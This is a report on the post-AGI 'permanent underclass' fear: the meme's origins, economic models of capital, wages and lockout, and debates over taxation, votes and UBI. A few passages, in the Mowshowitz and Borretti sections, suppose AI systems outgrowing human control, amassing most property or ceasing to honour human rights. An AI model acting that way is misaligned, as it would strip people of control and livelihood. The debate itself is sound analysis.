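# The fear of a "permanent underclass" after AGI

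## What the phrase means and how it spread

"Permanent underclass" is a slogan for the fear that artificial intelligence will take over paid work within a few years, and that anyone who owns nothing of value by then will never get rich. The phrase spread through Silicon Valley during 2025, partly as a joke. In 2026 a US senator and writers in Chinese, Arabic and Spanish started using it. It has no agreed definition, and people who argue about it often mean different things.

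### Four claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do nearly all the work employers now pay people to do. Labour is human effort, mental as well as physical. Capital is everything productive except human labour, such as machines, data centres and buildings, plus the financial claims on them, like shares. Readers easily take "capital" to mean cash. Rudolf Laine had to add a note correcting that misreading to *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an early version of the argument from the end of 2024.

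A compact statement of the theory comes from the journalist Jasmine Sun (2026), in *Silicon Valley Is Bracing for a Permanent Underclass*, an essay for The New York Times. People have "a limited window of time to build wealth" before AI and robots can fully replace human labour. After that, class positions freeze. The rich set superintelligent machines to work for them, and everyone else lives on meagre welfare. The story contains four claims:

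1. AI soon replaces nearly all paid work.
2. Income then goes to owners of capital.
3. People without capital cannot catch up.
4. Politics does not correct this.

For claim 1 to hold in full, robots have to improve along with software. Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old start-up founder whom Sun interviewed, imagined a future GPT model that "eats all software" and a Tesla robot that can do all physical labour. The end state is full automation, in which machines can do every job as well and as cheaply as people. Cost matters as much as ability because an employer has little reason to buy a machine that costs more than the worker.

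Claim 2 is about how a country's income is divided between workers' wages (the labour share) and the owners of capital (the capital share). Believers expect almost all of the income to go to the owners.

The word "permanent" comes from claim 3. *The Permanent Underclass*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that more money does not strictly buy better results today, and a talented founder with little capital sometimes beats a rich incumbent. That stops being possible once AI labour is cheaper than human labour and easier to scale up. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander, summarising Laine, adds that if everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone earns the same rate of return. Suppose one person starts with $10,000 in shares and another with $10 million. If both holdings grow a hundredfold, to $1 million and $1 billion,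 the second person is still a thousand times richer than the first, and someone who started with nothing still has nothing.

The small saver in that example is a millionaire who can never move up in rank, while the person with nothing depends on relatives, charity or the state. People use "permanent underclass" for both, but only the second belongs to an underclass in any ordinary sense. In this report, the phrase means people who lack capital when AI replaces paid work and can never acquire it afterwards.

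Governments could tax the owners and hand out income or shares, so the fear also depends on claim 4, that they won't do this or will hand out too little.

Few people accept all four claims. Nic Carter, a partner at the investment firm Castle Island Ventures, comes close: he wrote that everyone he knew expected the value of labour to collapse within "a few years max" while capital accumulated ever faster in its owners' hands. The programmer and writer swyx, in *The only Permanent Underclass are the ones who believe it is permanent*, agrees that gaps will widen but rejects claim 3, because AI also makes it easier to learn to code or start a company. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told Sun that the outcome is "basically a societal choice", which leaves claim 4 open.

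### The older underclass

The word "underclass" is much older than the meme. Gunnar Myrdal, a Swedish economist who wrote about American inequality in the early 1960s, usually gets the credit for introducing it. He used it for people whom the economy had left unemployed, unemployable or underemployed, and "more and more hopelessly set apart from the nation at large". In 1978 the sociologist William Julius Wilson applied the idea to poor Black Americans and argued that changes in the economy and technology had made their position permanent.

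Some web pages credit Myrdal with the whole phrase, but the attribution is unproven. One of them, *A 1962 Book About Factory Automation*, states that Myrdal "called it the permanent underclass" but gives no supporting quotation. The definition that scholars usually quote does not contain the word "permanent".

During the 1980s, the meaning of "underclass" shifted from people's economic position to their conduct. Isabel Sawhill, introducing a 1989 journal issue on the subject, listed violent crime, drug abuse, teenage pregnancy, illiteracy and joblessness as hallmarks of the underclass. According to City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"*, a conservative reply to Sun, Sawhill had in mind people who lived on welfare although they could work. The sociologist Herbert Gans objected that the word had become a racial code, and Wilson switched to "ghetto poor".

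Sun's essay gives a different history, in which "underclass" caught on in the 1960s as a name for factory workers whom automation had left behind. City Journal doubts this, with some justification. Myrdal's category included more than factory workers, and Sun's account skips the decades when the word carried a moral judgement. Still, the AI sense is closer to Myrdal's than to that of the 1980s, because it doesn't attribute people's position to their behaviour. But different people now feel threatened, and those joking about the underclass include software engineers who earned six-figure salaries at 22.

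### From forecast to meme

The earliest AI-related use found so far dates from August 2014. Pew Research Center had asked experts about AI and jobs, and Barbara Simons, a retired IBM computer scientist, answered that without far more spending on education "we will create a permanent underclass with low educational skills". Earlier examples may well exist, because both words were already common in debates about poverty. Simons described an underclass that people could escape through education, whereas in the later version no amount of education helps. RSIS's *The Future of Work* (2017), a Singaporean commentary, also raised the question of whether AI would produce a "new underclass" of displaced workers. Both sources are relevant to claim 1 but have little to do with who owns the machines.

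Laine and Alexander made the argument about ownership around the start of 2025, but without the slogan. It is unknown who first combined the two. Sun says the phrase spread in the Bay Area from about the middle of 2025. swyx, probably writing that autumn, when Anthropic was worth $183 billion, already called it a persistent piece of "gallows humor". Jayden Clark, who runs the satirical X account @creatine_cycle, gave the joke its standard form, a deadline followed by an absurd remedy, as in "You have 2 years to create a podcast...". On 31 December 2025, Clark promised followers that 2026 would be their year, and for 2027 wrote "welcome to the permanent underclass".

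Kyle Chayka then explained the joke to outsiders in The New Yorker. He traced much of the thinking to a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher turned investor. Van Badham responded to Chayka's article in a Guardian column of 15 October 2025, *AI might be creating a 'permanent underclass'*. Badham mistakenly wrote that Aschenbrenner had predicted a permanent underclass, and the mistake has persisted.

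Aschenbrenner's essay called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models could do the work of an AI researcher. From there, AI might improve itself without human help. This timeline gave the meme its short deadline, the "soon" in claim 1. Pulsar's *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?*, an analysis of social-media posts from the summer of 2026, found no sign that Aschenbrenner had ever used the phrase "permanent underclass" on a public forum. Such a search cannot cover private conversation, so the evidence suggests only that he never used the phrase in public.

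Sun's essay came out on 30 April 2026 and went viral. It opens by reporting that most people Sun knows in the industry "think the median person is screwed". *Notes on AI, Labor, and China* (Sun, 2026) says the reporting took two and a half months and more than 50 interviews with researchers, economists and policy people. Interviews on that scale are good evidence of a mood but little evidence of whether it is right, and Sun's essay notes that most economists and AI experts do not expect the extreme scenario.

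Sun was more exact some weeks later in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, an interview with the political scientist Rory Truex. Sun called the full theory "a meme and a hyperbole" and said most people in Silicon Valley do not sincerely hold it. But Sun found a weaker belief almost everywhere, that AI will by default increase inequality and make it harder to rise. Sun also thinks the industry overrates claim 1 because its members generalise from programming. Programming has plenty of public training data, and a computer can check whether code runs, but most jobs have neither advantage.

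In mid-May 2026 Deedy Das, a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, set off another round of debate with a long post about San Francisco. Das wrote that over five years about 10,000 people at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had each reached a fortune of well over $20 million, while everyone else felt that they could work all their lives in a good job, at less than $500,000 a year, and "never get there". *The haves and have nots of the AI gold rush* (2026) quotes Das's description of the headcount as a "back of the envelope AI calculation". At $500,000 a year, $20 million is forty years' pay before tax. Moneywise's *Viral social media post sparks debate* pointed out that the median American household earned $83,730.

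None of this requires AGI. Das was describing a gap between the well paid and the very rich in one expensive city, and called it "just a side-effect of capitalism" in a message to Business Insider for *Is 500k in SF the permanent underclass* (2026). Amadeo Pellicce, who leads product work at the coding company Replit, replied that labour can always create capital: "All you have to do is make something people want." That directly contradicts claim 3, but it holds only as long as people can still sell their work. Another user proposed the term "relative permanent underclass", which fits Das's subject better.

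Politicians had noticed the phrase by then. On 25 February 2026 the Democratic pollster David Shor told a room of AI employees in San Francisco that voters "don't want to be members of the permanent underclass". On 27 May Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), in *Why We Need to Tax AI*, attributed the phrase to unnamed "tech executives" to introduce a set of tax proposals. In January Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned of an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass". He meant people with "lower intellectual ability", a group that would grow as AI improved, whereas the meme's underclass is people without capital.

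The phrase's meaning changed again as it spread to other countries. A Financial Times article by Adam Shaw (2026), *¿La IA podrá crear una 'clase baja permanente'?*, ran in the Dominican Republic in August, and an Arabic version appeared in the United Arab Emirates on the 11th. Its Spanish summary calls San Francisco's language possibly exaggerated and warns of a two-tier labour market in which people still have jobs. In China, the finance account 格隆 (Gelong, 2026) introduced readers to Sun's essay in December in *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念* ("A terrifying concept is circulating in Silicon Valley"). It then questioned whether today's elite could expect to keep their position, since European nobles also thought theirs was permanent until they lost their armies, their thrones and much of their land in the First World War and its aftermath.

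### Escape, and what became of the joke

People who thought the time to build wealth was running out began to give "escaping the permanent underclass" as a reason for all sorts of decisions. Sun told Truex that people in their twenties commonly give it as the reason they have to take a particular job. Founders cite it as a reason to work "996", from nine in the morning to nine at night, six days a week. *Escape the Permanent Underclass*, a February blog post by Michael Taylor (2026), advises readers to own a home if they can, buy shares in companies that benefit from AI, join or found an AI start-up, and pay for the best tools. Taylor, who was spending $200 a month on Anthropic's coding tool, worried that people who fall behind now will be unable to afford stronger AI later. The post relies on an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, who argue that without a global tax on capital,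 nearly everything will end up belonging to whoever is richest at the transition, or to their heirs.

This advice assumes that shares and title deeds will still protect their owners after AGI. In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Fernando Borretti thinks they won't protect anyone, including billionaires. He argues that if machines make people useless, even a stake in Anthropic won't save its owner. Scott Alexander wrote a parody titled *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*.

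Meanwhile, people began using the phrase about subjects other than AI. Pulsar's analysis is the only attempt to map this change, and it needs some caution. Pulsar sells social-media research, and the article also advertises Saga, the AI agent used for the analysis. Saga collected posts containing the phrase and grouped them by similarity, without preset categories. The writer then sorted the groups under three headings. Pulsar does not state how many posts there were, which dates they covered or whether a person checked the grouping. Its figures, such as Anthropic's 26% share of all mentions of companies and people, are therefore hard to interpret. The individual posts are easier to trust because they have names and dates.

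People also used the phrase to express older grievances. On 19 May 2026, one user wrote that anyone who hadn't locked in a mortgage below 3% before 2022 was in the "permanent underclass forever". Crypto promoters pitched their coins as the way out. Others used the phrase to laugh at themselves, and Pulsar's writer noticed that people apply it to themselves and rarely to anyone else. Sun's readers on Instagram had less patience with the joke, and many told Sun that America already has an underclass and that they were in it.

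People even used the phrase to joke about the investor Aschenbrenner. In late July 2026, when his fund was losing billions of dollars, one user posted "Welcome back to the permanent underclass". Two days later, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage joked that everyone reading his post was in it too because they were not at Aschenbrenner's wedding.

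## What economic models say about lockout

The fullest economic case for claims 2 and 3 is *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford and the research group Epoch, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host. It assumes claim 1, without predicting when it will come true, and examines who would own what once machines could do all the work, if governments did not intervene.

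### Why more machines have meant higher wages

Trammell and Patel build on Thomas Piketty, the French economist who argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. The rich save a larger share of their income than the poor and earn higher returns, so they own more and more of the capital. Trammell and Patel accept that capital concentrates this way, but they deny that this kept widening income gaps in the past, because capital has always needed workers. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer. As capital accumulates, each extra machine earns less than the last, while each worker becomes more valuable and wages rise.

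How strong this effect is depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily capital replaces labour. If it is below 1, piling up capital lowers the capital share. If it is above 1, the share goes up. Economists often use this formula:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, a is the weight on capital, and the elasticity is 1/(1−ρ). Let a be 1/3 and L be 1, and suppose that workers earn what one more unit of labour would add to output. Raising K from 1 to 10 then gives these results:

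| | K = 1 | K = 10, elasticity 0.5 | K = 10, elasticity 2 | K = 10, perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.00 | 1.43 | 2.96 | 4.00 |
| Capital share | 33% | 5% | 61% | 83% |
| Wage | 0.67 | 1.36 | 1.15 | 0.67 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the owners of capital lose by accumulating it, because ten machines together earn a fifth of what the first one earned alone. At an elasticity of 2, the capital share nearly doubles, but the wage also rises by 72%. Wages can therefore rise while labour's share falls, so evidence for claim 2 is not in itself evidence that workers get poorer. In the last column, machines are perfect substitutes for workers, and adding more of them leaves the wage unchanged.

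The historical evidence favours an elasticity below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a 2019 review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, in which Knoblach and colleagues found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Capital's share of income in rich countries has also stayed between about 20% and 40%, although the amount of capital has grown enormously. Piketty's contrary evidence comes from mid-twentieth-century Britain and France, where capital was scarce relative to output. With an elasticity below 1, that scarcity should have raised capital's share, but the share dipped. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They add that the pattern reverses in Matthew Rognlie's 2014 recalculation, which excludes housing and allows for wear and tear.

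They have the stronger argument about the past, but all these estimates come from economies in which every product required human labor at some stage. In a debate that Patel hosted on 4 June 2026, Trammell pointed out that even for American computers and electronics, the capital share is only about 50% once the whole supply chain is counted. Past data therefore can't settle what happens when a supply chain requires no human labor at all.

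### When wages collapse

Wages fall when machines can do the same work for less. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and a machine can do exactly the same work for $3 an hour. Once there are enough machines to do all of this work, no employer will pay the worker more than $3 an hour.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) simulated how an economy might reach AGI. They split human work into small tasks and assumed that the tasks requiring the least computing would be automated first. Displaced workers move into the remaining tasks, which pushes wages down. But automation also makes investment more profitable, and the extra capital pushes wages up as long as some tasks still need people. Whether wages rise or fall depends on which process is faster.

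If machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish, output grows by roughly 2% a year and wages rise with it. If they take over everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes only five years, the collapse comes after about three. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large block of work but leaves a long tail of hard tasks. Wages collapse at first, then start growing again around year 9, when there is enough capital to make human labour scarce.

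When the wage "collapses" in this model, it falls to what a unit of capital earns, not to zero. With Korinek and Suh's settings, it drops from about 1.4 to 0.5 and stays there while the economy grows by 18% a year.

Two changes to the model help workers. If AI also speeds up research, wages eventually rise even under full automation, because new technology makes everything more productive, including people. Wages can also keep growing if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as judges and priests, which Korinek and Suh call "nostalgic jobs". But when the government in the model slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible, the economy eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had. Scarce land or minerals make things worse for workers. If minerals account for a tenth of output, wages peak after about ten years, even when some tasks always remain for people.

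These simulations are illustrations and bear only on claims 1 and 2. They contain a single typical household that does all the work and owns all the capital, so nobody in them can be locked out.

### Why gaps would stop closing

Modeling Claim 3 requires at least two households. If one starts with 100 and the other with 1, and both fortunes grow by 5% a year, the ratio between them stays at 100. If the poorer household also saves 2 a year from its wages, the ratio falls to about 2.7 in 50 years. Wages make such a difference because being able to save 2 a year indefinitely is worth as much, at 5%, as already owning 40. Even a household that starts with nothing has 419 after 50 years if it saves 2 a year.

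Trammell and Patel estimate how unequal incomes would be if wages no longer mattered. They use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital earned the same return, incomes would become as unequal as wealth. But they expect shares and start-ups, which mostly belong to the rich, to gain far more than ordinary houses, so they suggest an income Gini of 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

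The 0.95 is a guess, introduced with the word "say". The wealth figure is also uncertain, since Trammell replaced the essay's original figure of 0.83 after the bank UBS took the report behind it offline.

Inequality would stop rising at 0.95 only if everyone saved the same share of income, earned the same return and paid the same tax rate. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to save more, as they have in the past. Today the resulting inequality partly corrects itself, because more capital lowers returns and raises wages. Under full automation that would no longer happen, and the gap between those who save most and everyone else would keep widening indefinitely.

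They also expect the rich to earn higher returns. Big investors can pay for better advice and buy into private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. In the example without wages, if the richer household earned 7% and the poorer one still earned 5%, the ratio of their wealth would reach about 257 after 50 years and keep rising.

Trammell sounded less worried about returns in the June debate. He said OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public before long, and his best guess was that small investors would find it easier to own part of the whole economy. Unequal saving would remain, but it does not always favour the rich. A thrifty household with a small fortune can overtake a wealthy one that spends freely. Small fortunes might also buy a lot, since returns would be high or machine-made goods very cheap. As Trammell put it, "a little bit of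 savings will save a lot of people". Only people who own nothing would be completely locked out, because they would have no income to save from.

Death has also limited the concentration of wealth, because heirs squander money while young people with no money earn wages and save. Trammell and Patel think that trusts will get better at stopping heirs from spending, and that a family that loses its capital could never earn it back.

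*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) gives an idea of how much these interruptions matter. It simulates 2,000 people with unequal and long-lasting rates of return. Without taxes, the wealth Gini settled at about 0.63 rather than climbing towards 1. Wage earners kept buying shares, and newcomers with little wealth replaced about 2% of the population each period, and both processes limited inequality. Trammell and Patel expect both to fail, so the simulation doesn't refute them, but it suggests that unequal returns alone are not enough for gaps to widen without limit.

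Automation can make poor households worse off even while there is still plenty of work. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) compares the long-run state of a model economy with and without automation. Households in the model differ in skill and wealth, and they cannot insure against their skills losing value. In the optimistic scenario, automation raises total consumption by 18%, but average consumption among low-skill households with little wealth falls by 17% because they earn less and own almost nothing that gains in value.

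Poor households, whatever their skill, also make up a smaller share of the population in that scenario, about 20% with automation compared with 33% without it. People can still move between skill levels, so the result describes a harder life at the bottom but not a permanent class. In the pessimistic scenario, total consumption falls by half. With the same amount of automation, consumption nearly doubles if the model assumes that AI makes it easier, not harder, to move up to skilled work. Bayraktar chose the settings to compare scenarios, so none of these numbers is a forecast.

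### Countries that stop catching up

Trammell and Patel apply the same reasoning to countries. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they had plenty of underused labour and could quickly make it more productive by importing equipment and know-how. If machines can do all the work, extra workers are no longer an advantage, and countries' relative incomes per person stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. Oil or minerals would help some countries, but natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

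Anton Leicht reaches a similar conclusion in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, but his argument depends more on access to AI than on capital. He counts 193 countries without a leading AI developer. When Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a powerful model in April 2026, the first list included none outside the United States. Leicht fears that such delays for other countries will become normal and that their effects will compound.

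People on this "permanent periphery" would still have jobs and probably live better than today, but their countries would lose wealth and influence relative to the leading countries. Leicht mainly worries that middle powers will bring this on themselves by shutting out American AI in the hope of becoming self-sufficient. That would be an avoidable policy mistake, and it isn't claim 3 in the strict sense.

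Ownership could also shift. In one version of Wossnig's simulation, a country rents its AI from abroad and pays about an eighth of its output in licence fees every year. The foreign owners gradually buy up the country's capital until they hold about 70% of it. The fee is an assumption about a mature AI industry, and competition between AI companies could make it much smaller. In the June debate, Trammell advised poor countries to start buying into the AI supply chain now, either through a state fund or by helping citizens invest.

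### Objections and replies

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share will reach 100%. He thinks that could happen only if machines replaced people perfectly in every task or if capital grew without end. The second would require new machines to always earn more than they cost to own. Albrecht puts that cost at around 33% a year for AI hardware. Chips lose 30% of their value a year as they wear out and better ones appear, and the other 3% is the return savers want for waiting. If returns drop below the cost, investors stop adding capital, perhaps when its share of income is 70% or 80%.

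Albrecht is too quick to treat perfect replacement as a freak case. In Korinek and Suh's model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.5, but under full automation, when machines can do all the tasks, capital becomes a perfect substitute for labour in the economy as a whole. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Dos Capital* that it is odd to ask how easily capital replaces labour in a world where it has already done so.

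The point about costs is harder to answer. Under Korinek and Suh's parameters, capital returns 50% a year before depreciation, which would be enough, but nobody knows what the real figure would be. If Albrecht is right, claim 2 comes only partly true, and claim 3 is weaker too because people could still save from their wages.

Another objection is that people will keep paying for services from other people. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, who is in charge of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, calls this part of the economy the "relational sector". It includes teachers, nurses, therapists and anyone else whose presence is part of what the customer is buying. Imas draws on the history of farming. About 40% of American workers were on farms in 1900, and fewer than 2% are now. Food became cheap and people could eat only so much, so they spent the rest of their money on other things. If AI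 makes goods cheap, Imas expects spending to move towards human services in the same way.

The direct evidence is thin. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made art by 44% but that of AI-generated art by only 21%. This suggests that people see AI work as something that can always be copied, but art prints are very different from services such as nursing. Imas also argues only that the labour share will not fall to zero, and accepts that it may well fall. The argument works best for rich countries, and Imas worries about poorer ones that depend on exporting standard goods.

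Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, concedes that even a mild taste for human services could keep the labour share high. In one example, machine-made goods can give a person up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1:

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

With one unit each of machine-made goods and human services, people spend about 9% of their income on human services. If machine-made goods become ten times as plentiful and human services do not, that share rises to about 99%, because hardly anyone wants more machine-made goods.

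Trammell nevertheless expects the share to fall. One reason is that people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in 1400 might have predicted that once everyone had enough horses, yurts and yogurt, people would spend all their money on singers, but singers still get only a tiny part of what we spend. Human services also take time to enjoy, and an evening spent at a concert can't be spent on entertainment made by AI. In addition, some rich people never feel they have enough capital. They save the most, so in the long run they determine where most of the money goes.

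Imas answered in the June debate that tycoons have usually ended up spending their fortunes, for example on libraries. Patel replied that they did so because they were going to die. Neither side can prove its case, because much depends on whether AI creates new things to want faster than people tire of the old ones, and Imas admitted that economists have no data on this.

Even a high labour share might not help most people, because a few star performers could earn nearly all of it. A low labour share might not hurt most people if wages rise, which Trammell thinks could well happen after full automation, as long as machines' advantage over people is larger at some tasks than at others. People would then specialise in the tasks where their disadvantage is smallest and trade with the owners of machines. Korinek and Suh's model excludes this possibility by assuming that people and machines are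 equally good at every automated task, which is one reason wages collapse in it.

Mowshowitz accepts Trammell and Patel's arithmetic and calls their conclusion "basic math" if the premises hold. But those premises include the unstated assumptions that people survive, stay in control of machines far cleverer than they are, and continue to own capital. Mowshowitz sees no reason to expect this. The best investors in such an economy would be AIs, and if the law let them own property, they would end up with nearly all of it. Gaps would still widen without limit, but today's rich and their heirs would lose out along with everyone else. Economic models cannot test this because human ownership of capital is one of their starting assumptions.

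Mowshowitz also doubts that inequality would matter much if people did stay in control. He argues that someone who was a thousand times richer than today and no longer aged would have little reason to mind that other people owned galaxies. But this argument doesn't cover people who own nothing and can't sell their labor.

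## Would property, votes and public support survive?

Claim 4 is that people who own nothing and can't sell their work would get too little public support, or none. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on the economics, because no society has ever had a population whose work was worthless. Both sides argue from incentives and history.

### Lost leverage

Rudolf Laine's December 2024 essay starts with the difficulty of buying talent today. Talented people are rare and hard to recognise, and many of them care about things other than pay. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had better funding for most of its history, but SpaceX far surpassed it. AI would remove this obstacle, because a company with one AI that was an excellent researcher could run as many copies as it could afford.

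Most routes from poverty to great success would close at the same time. Investors could fund hundreds of AI-run start-ups without needing founders, and scientific discovery would no longer depend on human talent. Laine expects politics to change least, because voters probably want human politicians.

Laine also clarifies in the note to readers that the essay's main worry is people in general losing their leverage, rather than inequality. Since the Industrial Revolution, states have usually become stronger by educating their people and allowing them a good deal of freedom. People could also strike or mutiny to withhold what the state needed. Once AI runs the economy and the army, neither of these protects people. A government might still pay a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, but people would have little except their votes to make it continue. By Laine's figure,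 only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy.

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Laine, extends this argument by comparing AI with oil. A government that lives on oil revenue doesn't need productive taxpayers, so it gains little by building schools. Drago and Laine fear that AI will put every government in this position, with revenue coming from AI companies instead of oil. Most rich countries are still far from that point. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country and 6.5% in the United States.

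The oil comparison supports a narrower conclusion than the series draws. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had lived under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to how threatened rulers feel. Resource wealth therefore doesn't always lead a government to neglect its people, but whether an autocrat is generous may depend on how threatened he feels. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has spread the benefits widely.

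Laine also relies on Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes every large fall in inequality to war, revolution, state collapse or plague. This is a good reason to doubt that governments would ever share out ownership equally. It is a weaker guide to poverty, because peaceful governments have paid for pensions and welfare while the rich stayed rich. Laine accepts that an AI economy could easily provide material comfort for everyone.

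### Would voters get a share?

Trammell and Patel think sharing the wealth would become easier in one way. Governments hesitate to tax high incomes heavily because people might work less or start fewer companies. If machines do all of that, there is no human effort left to encourage. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than a salary. In an early reply to Laine on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander similarly argued that voters who accept billionaires for the sake of economic growth might feel differently about "immortal unemployed plutocrats". He found it "pretty likely" that governments would step in.

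But owners can invest elsewhere, and full automation would make that easier. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are and puts all new investment into the other country. At a return of 5%, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the high-tax one after roughly a decade. At a return of 100%, this takes less than a year. Machines would probably also become obsolete sooner, and owners could build the replacements abroad. And a factory that needs no workers can go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or space.

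Today other countries can put pressure on tax havens, because small populations keep the havens' economies small. Under full automation, a haven that attracted enough capital could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. This would make it even harder for governments to agree on the global capital tax that Trammell and Patel consider necessary. Governments could tax land and other natural resources, which can't be moved abroad, but these earn too little of the world's income for such a tax to be enough.

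This argument casts more doubt on equality than on basic support. In a vastly richer economy, even a low tax could pay for a decent income for everyone, as long as voters still controlled the government.

Property, votes and public support might not survive. According to one well-known account, democracy spread because industrial workers had economic power and could organise. If AI takes away that power, people could lose the vote too, and a government with a robot army could put down a revolt without popular support. Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the ability to do damage, which may remain widespread after most people can no longer do useful work. They hope for a system, not yet designed, in which ordinary people have enough of this power to demand a say but too little to devastate the world.

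*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) offers more solid evidence. Nearly every developed country makes large, lasting payments to people whose work has little market value, including the disabled and especially the elderly. So governments don't automatically abandon people who produce nothing. But the elderly are an imperfect comparison, because they vote, most of them used to work, and the workers who pay for them expect to grow old too. After AGI, a small group of owners would be paying for everyone else and would never expect to need the money themselves. Disabled people who have never worked are a closer match, but supporting a minority costs far less than supporting almost everyone.

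Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, complains that the meme treats ownership as the only thing that matters. Many pensioners, for example, own little but have considerable political influence. Krier and Laine disagree about where that influence comes from. People can keep it without capital if laws and elections have force of their own, but it won't last if that force has always depended on the state's need for workers and soldiers.

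Rising inequality could give the rich more political power or provoke a backlash against them. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, thinks mass unemployment unlikely but fears that a fall in labour's share of income will strengthen the very rich, who already have too much political power in the United States. A political science preprint, *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences*, adds that the concentration of capital has given technology companies a greater interest in capturing their regulators. Nathan Gardels, in *Extreme Inequality Presages The Revolt Against It*, predicts a backlash: "When inequality is too vast to last, it doesn't." He appeals to a Daoist principle about reversals in history, which is weak evidence. A revolt would also need the kind of leverage that Laine expects people to lose.

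### Would getting rich help?

Borretti thinks that shares won't save even billionaires, and pictures the automated economy as a pyramid, with machines doing the work at the bottom and the state enforcing property rights at the top. Between them is a thin layer of shareholders whom neither needs. In a war for survival, the state would seize their companies. Governments now have a reason to hold back, since people work and invest less if they expect the state to take the proceeds, but AI systems would keep working under the new owner. Later the politicians and generals would lose control too, because countries that let AI make the decisions would react faster and win.

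Wartime seizures show that property depends on the state, but not that war usually ends private wealth. Britain and the United States requisitioned a great deal during the Second World War, and both still had private companies and rich people afterwards. Borretti answers that owners were useful then and won't be in the future.

Borretti says the crux is that the rich have little political power. Krugman believes they have a lot of it today. After AGI, their power may depend on whom AI systems obey. A company's owners might be able to resist a government if the systems put the company's orders first, but would be as helpless as Borretti thinks if the systems put the government's first. In his reply to Laine, Alexander suggested that a polite letter from the White House might be enough to get a government-first rule into the documents that specify how AI models should behave.

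Alexander is much less worried about oligarchs than Laine is. In January 2026, on Astral Codex Ten, he placed rule by oligarchs on a "tiny shoreline" between human extinction and plenty for everyone. He argued that even there, people outside the elite would be fine, because Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so at worst they would own a moon in one of his galaxies. The post is partly a joke and doesn't explain why the shoreline would be so small. Relying on such giving would also leave everyone dependent on a few donors. Trammell and Ho include philanthropy in their list of possible arrangements, but know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

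The earlier essay has a better argument. If everyone received $50,000 a year and investments grew a thousandfold in the first year, someone who invested half the payment would have $25 million. A dependable UBI would therefore undermine claim 3 as well as claim 4, as long as people could save part of it and small investors earned good returns.

Borretti doubts that machines far cleverer than people would keep honouring human property rights, which would make getting rich useless. Alexander considers getting rich mostly unnecessary, and has argued in reply to another critic that the old order could survive through inertia, because the people in charge benefit from it and would have little time to replace it. Getting rich would make a decisive difference only if property survives and public support fails.

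swyx is talking about an earlier period. He expects AI to sort people by "agency", the willingness to learn and act, more than by intelligence. Laine agrees with swyx that AI is making entrepreneurship easier at the moment. They part over whether AI stays a tool that needs someone to direct it. If it does, swyx is right that people can still rise. But his examples can't show what happens after claim 1 has come true, because in all of them human effort still pays.

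Skilled work is also a route upwards, and in *The End Of Upward Mobility*, Branko Milanović and Nils Gilman (2026) expect AI to close it. Milanović, an economist who studies inequality, coined the word "homoploutia" for being rich in both wages and capital. About 3% of Americans are in the top tenth for wages, for income from capital and for total income, compared with under 1% of Mexicans. A family with both kinds of income still has its salaries if its shares fall and can live on its investments if someone loses a job, but AI threatens the salaries.

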